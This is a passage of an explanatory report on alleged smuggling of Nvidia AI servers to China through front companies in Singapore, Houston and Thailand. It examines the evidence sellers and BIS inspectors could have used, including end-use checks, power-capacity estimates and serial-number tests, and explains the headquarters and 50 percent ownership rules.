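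The payments did not match the shipments either. ALX received no money from the companies to which it had supposedly exported the chips. It was paid instead by companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Earthmade's money, by contrast, came from shipping companies. Both buyers' bank accounts contained evidence that someone other than the declared user was paying.

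Prosecutors also point out that Geng and Yang founded ALX shortly after the licence requirement began. Any seller could have found this in California's company registry, but the same is true of many honest companies. The messages that agents say they found on the defendants' phones are stronger evidence. According to the Justice Department, they show Geng and Yang discussing how to ship controlled chips to China through Malaysia to avoid American law. The government obtained the phones only after searching the ALX office, shortly before the arrests. Neither defendant entered a plea at the first hearing. A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond, and the court set the arraignment for 11 September 2025.

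### How BIS checks on end users abroad

The inquiry in Singapore was an end-use check, a government visit or inquiry to confirm that the declared user exists and has the goods. BIS export control officers posted at American embassies and consulates make many of these checks. Other Commerce Department staff abroad and BIS agents on short trips from the United States also make some.

Before BIS decides on a licence application, an officer can check whether the customer is a real company with a plausible use for the goods. An officer can also visit after delivery and ask to see the goods. The declared sale to Singapore needed no licence in 2023, so BIS had no application to prompt a visit beforehand. For most chip sales in Southeast Asia at that time, any government check would come after the servers had left the United States.

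BIS usually did not carry out an end-use check, because it could make only a small number of them. In the early 2020s, it reported roughly 1,000 to 1,500 a year worldwide, for all controlled goods. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years a single officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia. If a dozen officers made all 1,500 checks, each would have to complete more than two a week, including travel and reports. ALX alone made at least 21 shipments to the region. BIS therefore has to choose which shipments to follow up, and it has little reason to choose one whose export filing names an ordinary-looking company and claims that no licence is needed.

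When an officer cannot confirm that a company is genuine, BIS can place it on the Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer supply the company under licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying for a licence. Even for goods that need no licence, they must first get a signed statement in which the company gives the end use and agrees to accept a check. BIS can also move a company to the Entity List, for example when a foreign government keeps preventing a check.

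These measures work best against a company with a business to lose. A real distributor on the Unverified List will want to cooperate to get off it. Listing a company that exists only as a name on an invoice does little, since whoever supplied the name can supply another. In ALX's case, the failed check mattered mainly because it led back to a company in California, where agents could examine accounts, search an office and arrest people.

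A failed check also doesn't show where the chips are. The officer could report that the customer was missing, but not that the servers were in Shanghai. Prosecutors needed the payments and messages to establish that. An officer who does find servers at the right address must still establish that they are working machines from the sale in question. Staged inspections are a central allegation in the Super Micro case.

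### Hao Global: a buyer with no foreign customer to check

A Singapore address can at least be visited, but some buyers avoid giving a foreign address by telling the seller that the chips will stay in the United States.

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers by misdescribing the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million came from China to finance the scheme. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

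Two BIS agents give more detail in sworn statements supporting charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Both agents describe purchases by an unnamed "Houston Company-1", whose location and dates match Hao Global's. O'Neill (2025) writes in *Criminal Complaint* that the company bought at least $60 million of chips from a large American technology company, with money from various entities, some of them in China. O'Neill says people in the wider network obtained chips through intermediaries by claiming that the goods were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand that required no licence.

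A seller has little to check when a customer is in Texas and has American users, because there is no foreign registry to search or address abroad to visit. The certification that BIS recommends for domestic customers would at least require the buyer to give an installation address, which the seller could compare with property and power records.

On 14 March 2025, Houston Company-1 arranged to pick up chips at the seller's distribution centre. The next day the chips reached a logistics company's warehouse in New York, at the request of a second logistics company, based in China. A seller may not learn where goods go if the customer collects them. The warehouse company knew who had requested the storage, but O'Neill says its orders usually listed only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, without the description of contents that such papers normally include. The seller and the warehouse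 company each had only some of the facts, and either might have become suspicious if it had seen the other's papers.

On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company and learned that pallets of Nvidia chips were in its New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, went there and saw workers disguising the products' origin. BIS then detained the chips.

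A public record connected one of the payers with mainland China. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) notes that certain public financial records describe a Hong Kong logistics company as part of the corporate network of a technology company in Shenzhen. The Hong Kong company had sent at least $1.5 million directly to Houston Company-1. Anyone could have found the connection once they knew who had paid, but the American seller dealt with a buyer in Houston and had no obvious reason to look up a logistics company in Hong Kong.

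Fox also alleges that after BIS detained the goods, Yuan and others prepared false information about the ultimate customer to persuade the agency to release the goods. Yuan ran an IT company in Virginia, a subsidiary of a Beijing company. If the allegation is true, investigators had to test a second set of declarations, written by people who already knew the government was suspicious. Yuan and Gong were in custody in December 2025. The charges against them were unproven, and Hsu's guilty plea does not settle their cases.

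### What the sellers could have seen

The timing of each piece of evidence explains why investigators could build cases from material that would not have stopped the original sales.

| Evidence | Who could have seen it before the sale | Who brought it out, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A property company's name on Janford's orders | Its direct supplier, whom prosecutors accuse of taking part | Federal investigators, by November 2025 |
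| Janford's lack of property deals | A seller could have looked for signs of a property business but not proved that there was none | Federal investigators, by November 2025 |
| ALX's formation soon after October 2022 | Any seller, from the state registry | Investigators, by August 2025 |
| ALX's customer missing from its address in Singapore | Any seller that searched the registry or sent a visitor | An export control officer, before the August 2025 arrests |
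| ALX's 21 or more shipments to freight companies | No seller, except perhaps for shipments made before a repeat order | Investigators with access to export filings |
| Payments to ALX and Earthmade from unexpected parties | The companies' banks | Investigators with bank records |
| The email about Earthmade's 27 servers | Nobody, since it followed the sale | Prosecutors, in September 2026 |
| Houston Company-1's chips in a New York warehouse | Nobody, since the chips arrived there after collection | BIS agents, in May 2025 |

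The missing Singapore customer is the only item in the table that was both strong evidence and available to a seller before shipment. Janford's name was visible too, but only to the supplier now accused alongside its owners. The evidence about money is much stronger than a recent founding date or an odd name, but sellers rarely see it. A seller could ask a reseller for the end user's purchase order and proof of the end user's payment. A dishonest reseller might forge both, but the seller could ask the bank to confirm the payment.

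Another prosecution offers some evidence that checks can work before a sale. The Justice Department alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies as purported buyers, and that one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023. Nvidia said in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the would-be smugglers had failed its due diligence and received no chips from Nvidia. The company has an interest in showing that its process works. Its account describes a check on the declared foreign buyer, which was also the most important check for ALX and Earthmade.

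Some of these cases may have progressed since their last announced hearings. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence across five prosecutions, including those in Tampa and Houston. It did not identify the case in which the evidence was excluded.

### Charges in Singapore and Taiwan

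Prosecutors in two other places have brought cases about where servers really went, and they approached the question differently.

In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud. According to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, prosecutors say that two of them, Woon and Wei, conspired to deceive Dell and Super Micro about the end use and onward shipment of servers bought in 2024. The men allegedly said that the servers would not pass to unauthorised third parties. Chambers puts the alleged fraud at US$250 million, within a wider matter involving servers worth more than US$390 million. The judge set bail at S$600,000 to S$1 million over the defence's objections. The charges were still unproven at that stage, and the court scheduled another hearing for 2 May 2025.

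The American cases are largely about sending controlled chips to China without a licence. In Singapore, the alleged offence is lying to the seller, with the server makers as the victims. Prosecutors there have to prove what the buyers declared and that they knew it was false. They may be able to do so without tracing every server to its final location, which can be very hard once equipment has crossed a second border.

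The seller's end-user certification may help to convict a buyer of fraud even if it fails to prevent the sale, because the case would be much weaker without a clear written promise about end use and resale. This includes cases in countries that do not enforce American export rules as their own.

In the Taiwanese case, EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, a port city, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* also mentions an indictment of nine people in Taiwan over B300 chips, but dates it to September. The allegations are unproven, and neither report includes a response from the accused.

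If the Keelung figures are right, 57 percent of the servers went to China. Neither report accounts for the other 56 servers. If they had been at the declared site, a visitor would have found a real company with B300 servers at the right address. The visitor would have discovered the diversion only by counting the servers and comparing their serial numbers with the sales records.

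## OBON and Super Micro: whether the buyer could house the servers

Counting servers on site can reveal that some are missing, but only after the seller has shipped them. Before shipping a large order, a seller can check whether the buyer has anywhere to run the servers. This check matters most in the case of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors in that case say that one customer in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, more than eight times the amount in the Earthmade case.

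### The sales and the charges

Federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people on 19 March 2026. Wally Liaw had co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Steven Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a firm that prosecutors call Company-1 to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its Taiwan facilities, and from there they went to Company-1. Prosecutors say Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China without a licence.

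Company-1 made the purchases in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The department gives no total for shipments to China over the whole period, and the amount that reached China may be lower than the $2.5 billion Company-1 spent.

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON Corp, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and said Alibaba was one of the final customers, according to MGR Online's *งานเข้า! สหรัฐฯ สงสัยว่าชิป Nvidia ถูกลักลอบส่งขาย 'จีน' ผ่านบริษัทใน 'ไทย'*, which relays Reuters. Alibaba told Reuters it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reuters could not reach OBON, which is not a defendant. Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super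 Micro Servers to China* reports that OBON's chief executive denied any involvement.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the checks that would have raised questions about Janford and ALX would have found little wrong with this buyer. According to Head Topics, OBON said publicly in May 2024 that it planned to use Super Micro's servers for Siam AI Cloud, a company that Nvidia later made an official cloud partner. A seller checking OBON would have found a public AI business that matched its orders.

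Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His lawyer declined to comment. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

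Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. That article gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but on 1 December EconoTimes reported that he was due in court on 3 May 2027, without saying whether the trial would begin then. Chang was still a fugitive. Sun's plea settles only his own guilt, so prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw and Chang.

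Super Micro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later argued that the people involved had deceived the company. After an independent review in August 2026, Super Micro said that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement does not cover Liaw, who had left. Shareholders have sued the company, accusing it of hiding its dependence on illegal sales to China.

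The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts the buyer's share of Super Micro's earnings in 2024 and 2025 at 5%. A customer that large was hard to overlook, and Super Micro could easily have afforded to investigate it thoroughly. But Super Micro also stood to lose a lot of revenue if the investigation found problems.

### How much power $2.5 billion of servers needs

The number of servers has to be estimated from the dollar total. The 27 H100 servers in the Earthmade case cost about $281,000 each, and at that price $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, and Nvidia rates its own eight-chip model, the DGX H100, at up to 10.2 kilowatts. At about 10 kilowatts each, 8,900 servers would need 89 megawatts at full load. Cooling and electrical losses might add 30 percent in a hot country, for a total of about 116 megawatts.

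Newer servers cost considerably more and draw more power. Nvidia rates the DGX B200, which uses a later chip, at about 14.3 kilowatts. The table compares the first estimate with two others. One uses the average price in the 2023 order that allegedly named Thai companies as purported buyers (750 servers for $170 million), and the other assumes that a B200 server costs $450,000.

| Price per server | Servers for $2.5 billion | Power per server | Servers alone | With 30 percent for cooling and losses |
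|---|---|---|---|---|
| $281,000 (H100, Earthmade case) | 8,900 | 10 kW | 89 MW | 116 MW |
| $227,000 (2023 order) | 11,000 | 10 kW | 110 MW | 143 MW |
| $450,000 (B200, assumed) | 5,600 | 14.3 kW | 80 MW | 104 MW |

The results differ less than the prices because each B200 server needs more electricity, but the same money buys fewer of them. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials have cited 100 megawatts, which is within this range. The estimate would be too high if much of the money paid for servers without AI chips or for other equipment that uses little power for its price.

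A seller would have seen the $2.5 billion only as one order after another, and the early orders were much easier to house. Company-1 became one of Super Micro's largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in one fiscal quarter, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*. At the Earthmade price, that is about 350 servers needing 3.5 megawatts, which a tenant could rent in an ordinary commercial data centre.

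The servers allegedly diverted in the spring of 2025 were worth $510 million and went through Company-1 in roughly three weeks. That sum buys about 1,800 servers, which need 18 megawatts of power. BIS advises closer scrutiny at 10 megawatts, which corresponds to only 1,000 servers, or $281 million. It published that advice on 13 May 2025, as those three weeks were ending, so Super Micro could not have followed it for most of these shipments. But a server maker knows how much power its products need, and Super Micro could have added up the orders without any advice.

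The calculation reveals little about small orders. Earthmade's 27 servers would need about 0.27 megawatts, and almost any commercial data centre could house them. Someone who splits a large purchase among many buyers can keep each order small, so the calculation works best for a party that can see all the orders together.

### Looking for the site in Thailand

Dent reports that Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. If that means 200 to 400 megawatts, a 100-megawatt site would make up a quarter to a half of the country's total. It would be one of the largest AI data centres in Thailand, and builders, electricity officials and rival operators would probably know about it.

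A far smaller project near Bangkok is publicly documented. The Japanese company Datasection is buying 587 servers with 4,696 B200 chips for a planned data centre there, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. Jing (2026), in *Pegatron unit ASRock Rack wins order to supply 587 GPU servers*, reports that Datasection and its supplier, ASRock Rack, announced the order and said the site would serve American companies. At 14.3 kilowatts each, those servers need about 8.4 megawatts. Company-1's purchases would fill more than ten such sites.

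However, Datasection's shares trade in Tokyo, so it has to tell investors about large orders. A private company can stay quiet, and many do so for the sake of customers who want confidentiality. The absence of a press release is therefore weak evidence. Other records are harder to do without:

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Why the buyer's name might be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
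| Construction permit | Local authority | The size and owner of a new building | The buyer rents, so the permit is in the landlord's name |
| Grid connection | The electricity authority for the area | How many megawatts the site can draw, and from when | The landlord is the customer, or the authority keeps the details private |
| Investment approval | Thailand's Board of Investment | The value, and often the capacity, of the project | The company never applied for tax incentives |
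| Lease | Landlord and tenant | The hall, the dates and the power reserved | Leases are private, so the seller has to ask |
| Annual accounts | Thailand's business registry | Servers as assets, or revenue from reselling them | Companies file months after the year ends |

The grid connection is the most useful of these, because nobody can run 90 megawatts of servers without one. A load that size usually needs a high-voltage line and a substation, which take a long time to build and are visible in satellite images. If a Thai company buys $2.5 billion of servers, honest accounts should normally show whether it kept or sold them. A sale would contradict a declaration that the company was the end user.

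Rented space is the best innocent explanation for a missing site. Company-1 could have spread its servers over nine or ten 10-megawatt halls owned by several landlords, so no permit or grid connection would be in its name. A seller can test this by asking for a list of the halls and confirming each one with its landlord, who knows how much power the tenant has reserved and how much it uses. The explanation becomes less plausible as the orders grow, because larger orders need more halls, and other tenants already occupy many of the existing ones.

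A buyer might also say that its building is not finished. Chips were scarce in these years and waits were long, so ordering ahead made sense. The buyer should still be able to produce a land title or lease, a construction permit and an agreement with the electricity authority that gives a connection date. It should also be able to say where it will keep the servers until then. If the opening is repeatedly delayed while the orders continue, the seller has a good reason to stop shipping.

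Super Micro's compliance team seems to have looked into capacity. As Company-1's purchases grew, the team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

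If this is true, somebody expected the compliance team to ask where the servers would go, and prepared an answer. A lease from the buyer is only another statement by the buyer, even if it has a landlord's signature. The seller has to find the landlord independently, through a property record or the data centre's published telephone number, and ask whether the lease is real. A careless caller might miss one false lease, but passing off ten would require ten landlords, or people posing as them, to give matching answers.

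### Is a start-up's growth plan a red flag?

The servers contained Nvidia chips, although Nvidia did not sell the servers to Company-1. American officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. According to Dent, Nvidia replied that a start-up's plan to grow is not a red flag.

This is right in a narrow sense. Every new cloud company plans to become much bigger, and lenders and investors expect to see such a plan before they provide money. If sellers treated ambition as suspicious, they would mostly supply companies that were already large. BIS's list includes unconfirmed data-centre capacity but not growth plans, and an honest start-up can address the capacity concern by renting a suitable hall before delivery.

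But a growth plan is easy to write, and a seller who accepts one as the explanation for a missing data centre is relying on the sort of document that a front company would have ready. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes court records from the separate case about purported Thai buyers. According to those records, one of the accused allegedly told another that a company had a convincing website with pitch decks and financial records, and the other replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier. The second man's lawyer declined to comment, and the first did not respond.

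Nvidia's argument is also much stronger for a first order than for later ones. When a start-up buys its first 300 servers, the seller can judge only its intentions. By the time it wants 2,000 more, the first 300 should be running somewhere, and the seller can ask to see them. Company-1 had bought from Super Micro since 2024, so by the spring of 2025 it was more useful to check where its earlier servers were than to review its growth plan.

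Requests for parts and technical help offer another check, because thousands of working AI servers break down often enough to produce a steady flow of them. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and presented this as a reason diversion fails. The same policy could also help detect diversion. If a customer has bought thousands of servers but almost never asks for repairs, the servers may be idle or somewhere else, though the customer may instead have its own technicians and spare parts.

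Nvidia supplies chips to Super Micro, Dell and many of their competitors, so it could also do something a single server maker cannot: add up the chips meant for Thailand and compare their power needs with the power available in the country's data centres. The total might be unreasonable even if each manufacturer's orders looked reasonable. Nvidia would need to know the final destination of the chips it sells to these companies, and it may learn that only from them.

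Nvidia would also need staff for these checks. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees work in trade compliance. A small team can do a calculation like the one above in an afternoon, but confirming leases and grid connections for hundreds of customers in several languages takes many more people. Nvidia can ask its server makers to do part of that work.

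Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other partners to suspend deliveries of its AI servers to Thailand and neighbouring countries. The United States had begun to require licences for Thailand a week earlier. A general freeze stops buyers with working data centres as well as those without. A check that required proof of power and space would therefore have been better for honest Thai start-ups.

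### What the auditors and inspectors saw

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team visited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented and recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors say that the team saw non-working copies and that the real servers had already gone to China.

If all 2,107 servers had been real, they would have made up about a quarter of the 8,900 in the estimate above. Some of the other purchases may have come after August, but the count alone could not show where the rest of the earlier ones were. The count had to be compared with everything Company-1 had received by that date.

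The location should also have raised a question. Company-1 had declared that it would use the servers, but servers stored in a warehouse are not in use. At the Earthmade price, 2,107 of them cost about $593 million. If a server loses its value evenly over five years, leaving that many idle wastes nearly $10 million a month. A buyer might accept this for a short time while waiting for a data hall to open, but it should be able to say which hall and when it will open.

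The indictment also alleges that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. DIGITIMES says the aim was to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where the servers were supposed to be. EconoTimes, also citing the indictment, reports that one auditor was away and lodging with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Liaw was a founder and director of the company whose compliance staff were trying to hold the shipments. If the allegations are true, people with an interest in the sales could influence who counted the servers and what they saw, so a more careful count would not have been enough.

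The Commerce Department did its own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for it and put new serial-number labels on them, and that surveillance cameras recorded the work. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and replied to questions. The department did not say in its announcement whether the visiting officer recognised the dummies at the time.

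The December visit could not confirm the result of the August audit because it involved some of the same dummies. Both visits would have depended on equipment that the same group of people had chosen to display, but an official who compared the reports might have found matching models in a similar place and felt reassured.

A larger sample would not have solved this, because counting boxes and reading labels does not test whether a server works. Nearly all of the servers in the August audit were allegedly dummies, so testing one or two properly should have been enough. If only half of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, an inspector who tested 20 at random would have about a one in a million chance of missing every dummy. If a tenth were dummies, the chance would be about 12 percent.

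An inspector can choose servers to switch on, then compare the serial number stored in each machine's electronics with its label and the seller's records. A non-working copy fails this check at once. The check takes time and a suitable power supply, which a warehouse may lack, so the seller may have to insist on seeing the servers installed in a data centre. The seller should choose the inspector, and nobody who earns money from the sale should have a say in the choice.

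Gerut reports that the Trump administration wants $450 million and 1,077 posts for fiscal 2027, enough to double the staff working on export controls. Extra officers could visit more sites, but they can be deceived in the same way if they only count boxes.

For a large customer, electricity use is a good check on what a visitor sees. Running at half their rated power, 2,107 H100 servers would draw more than 10 megawatts day and night, which would show on the data centre's meters and bills. With the customer's permission, a seller could ask the landlord or the electricity authority to confirm the figures. A steady load of the right size would be good evidence that large machines were running there. The seller would still have to check serial numbers to know that they were the servers it had sold, and rental contracts to learn who was using them.

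## The headquarters and 50 percent rules: tracing a customer's owners

Electricity bills can confirm that servers are running at a declared address, but they don't show who owns the company running them. Ownership matters under two American rules. The licensing test for AI chips depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The other rule, which BIS adopted in September 2025 and has since suspended, extends the Entity List's restrictions to a customer if companies on that list own half or more of it.

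### Where a company has its headquarters

The headquarters test dates from November 2023, but for about a year sellers could not be sure that it still applied to the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test into another section of the regulations, so when BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce that rule, exporters wondered whether the test no longer applied either, as Crowell & Moring explains. A seller who thought so might have shipped servers to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without applying for a licence.

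On 31 May 2026, BIS answered that the test had remained in force throughout and applied in every country outside the United States. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the test also covers servers and other products containing the chips. Genuine data centre operators that otherwise follow the rules may keep using and servicing the chips they have until BIS says otherwise. But Crowell & Moring advises suppliers that may have shipped without a licence to consider reporting themselves.

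The guidance defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent". The place of incorporation doesn't reliably show where a company is headquartered. Tencent, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Shenzhen. Tencent is well known, but a small cloud company is harder to judge if it has a registered office in Singapore, a chief executive who travels and most of its managers in Shenzhen. The registered office may be only a desk at a service provider. A seller can ask where the directors live and where the board meets, and can check job advertisements to see where the senior staff work. If the answers conflict, the seller has not established where the headquarters is, which BIS's 2025 guidance lists as a red flag.

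Identifying the parent company can be just as hard. Suppose a Chinese company holds 45 percent of a customer, and hundreds of small investors hold the rest. The Chinese company may well control the customer, but the guidance gives no percentage at which an investor becomes a parent. The guidance also refers to a parent "company", so it does not clearly cover a Malaysian firm whose only owner is a person living in Shenzhen. A seller would still have good reason to ask that person who the chips are for.

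### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

Before September 2025, the Entity List generally did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary abroad, and sellers could supply it until BIS found out and listed it too, unless they knew the goods were meant for the parent. In the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS said this approach made evasion easier and forced the agency to keep publishing new rules to catch up.

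The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. It treats owners on BIS's list of military end users, and those under certain Treasury sanctions, the same way. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's long-standing sanctions rule so that exporters could reuse checks they were already making.

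The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026 after a trade agreement between the United States and China. In exchange, China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to prolong the arrangement until 10 January 2027. BIS extended the suspension through that date without changing the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

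As of the beginning of December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out that BIS's decision may depend as much on trade talks as on compliance policy.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule leaves a smaller gap for AI chips than for other goods. If a listed Chinese company owns all of a Malaysian data-centre operator, the operator still needs a licence for AI chips because its ultimate parent is in China. The Affiliates Rule would extend the licence requirement to customers with listed owners but no parent in a D:5 country, such as a joint venture in which two listed Chinese companies own a quarter each and a Malaysian family owns half, or a subsidiary of a listed company from a country outside D:5.

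| | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller looks for | A customer or ultimate parent with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | Owners on the Entity List, the military end-user list or certain sanctions lists |
| Ownership threshold | None stated | 50 percent, adding all such owners together |
| Goods | AI chips and products containing them | Any goods for which the restricted owner would need a licence |
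| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |

### Three ownership charts

The obvious way to calculate an indirect stake under the 50 percent rule gives the wrong answer. These three cases assume that the Affiliates Rule is in force and that the customer itself is not on any list.

| Who owns the customer | Calculation | Does the rule cover the customer? |
|---|---|---|
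| Two listed companies own 25 percent each | 25 + 25 = 50 percent | Yes |
| A listed company owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of the customer | The holding company reaches the threshold, so its whole 50 percent stake counts | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49 percent of a holding company, which owns all of the customer | The holding company does not reach the threshold, so its stake does not count | No, but the 49 percent is a red flag |

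The two 25 percent stakes add up in the same way as those in BIS's Federal Register example, where one listed company owns 35 percent of a business and another owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, and BIS says the split does not matter. In that example, BIS restricts the larger owner more severely, so the business takes on that company's restrictions. The same restrictions would apply if the two companies swapped stakes, because the strictest treatment of any listed owner applies to the whole business.

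BIS applies the 50 percent rule one link at a time. Once listed owners hold 50 percent of a company, BIS treats that company as restricted and counts its full stake in the next company down. In the chain of two 50 percent stakes, a seller who multiplies one half by one half gets 25 percent and might wrongly conclude that the sale is safe. BIS extends its example to another company, half owned by the business with the 35 and 15 percent owners, and the rule covers that company too. Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reproduces a Treasury example with the same two 50 percent links and the same result.

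Neither of BIS's two worked examples involves a 49 percent stake. The Treasury counts indirect ownership only through companies in which restricted owners hold at least 50 percent, and BIS modelled its guidelines on the Treasury's. By that method, the listed company's 49 percent stake in the holding company doesn't count as indirect ownership of the customer. But if a second listed company holds 1 percent of the holding company, their combined stake reaches 50 percent and the rule covers the customer.

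Under this method, the rule covers a customer five levels below a listed company, with each company half owned by the one above, even though the listed company's economic interest in the customer is only about 3 percent. The rule does not cover a customer in which a listed company owns 49 percent and can appoint most of the directors, though that listed company may have far more influence. BIS chose to count ownership rather than control, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) explains. Control without majority ownership is still a red flag. So is a large minority stake, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025).

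A seller who finds that a listed company owns 49 percent of a customer should ask who owns the other 51 percent and whether the listed company's stake has changed recently. If it was 60 percent until last month, the seller should find out who bought the shares and with whose money. The new shareholder may be a real investor, or the sale may have been a way to get below the 50 percent threshold.

The Affiliates Rule applies to the businesses a listed company owns, not to the company's owners. A customer with a listed subsidiary is not restricted for that reason alone, although BIS advises caution because the customer might pass goods to the subsidiary.

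### When the seller cannot find the owners

Under the Affiliates Rule, a seller that knows a listed company owns part of the customer, but not how much, must find out the percentage before shipping. If it doesn't, it must get a licence, unless a licence exception applies. BIS added this duty to its "Know Your Customer" guidance as Red Flag 29.

The application must name the listed owners, describe the seller's search and explain why the search failed. If BIS finds during its review that the listed owners hold less than half, it returns the application and notes that the sale needs no licence on these grounds. Applying therefore lets the seller draw on the government's information when its own is insufficient.

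A seller who has found no sign of a listed owner can ship, but at its own risk. BIS enforces the rule under strict liability, so a seller can violate it without knowing about the ownership, though what the seller knew affects the penalty. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* criticizes BIS for not saying how hard a seller must look when nothing seems wrong. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that sellers cannot comply without tracing foreign customers to their ultimate beneficial owners. Commercial databases help, but Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warns that none has complete ownership data, and asks whether BIS would punish a seller whose database had missed an owner.

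BIS expected the rule to produce only about 245 more licence applications a year, across all goods and countries. This seems low for a duty that covers every foreign party to an export. BIS may have assumed that most sellers would drop a customer with listed owners rather than apply for a licence. A small start-up that cannot document its shareholders might then lose suppliers even if no listed company has a stake in it.

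Red Flag 29 probably does not bind anyone while the suspension lasts. Crowell & Moring tells clients that the duty continues, but the firm also says the suspension covers Part 732 of the regulations, where that red flag appears. This makes little practical difference for AI chips, because an untraceable parent is already a red flag under the 2025 guidance. Whatever the ownership percentages, nobody may supply a company that they know, or have reason to know, is acting as a front for a listed one.

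### What four registries show

A seller usually begins with the company registry in the customer's country. Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and mainland China let outsiders see some information about a company's legal owners, but they reserve most of what they collect about beneficial owners for officials.

| Registry | What an outside searcher can see | What is reserved mainly for officials |
|---|---|---|
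| Singapore: Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority | For a small fee, the address, business activities, directors and shareholders; since 2025, also whether a director or shareholder has declared nominee status | The people who control the company, and those for whom nominees act |
| Malaysia: Companies Commission | For a fee, the address, type of business, directors, shareholders and summary accounts | Beneficial owners, whom companies have had to report since 2024 |
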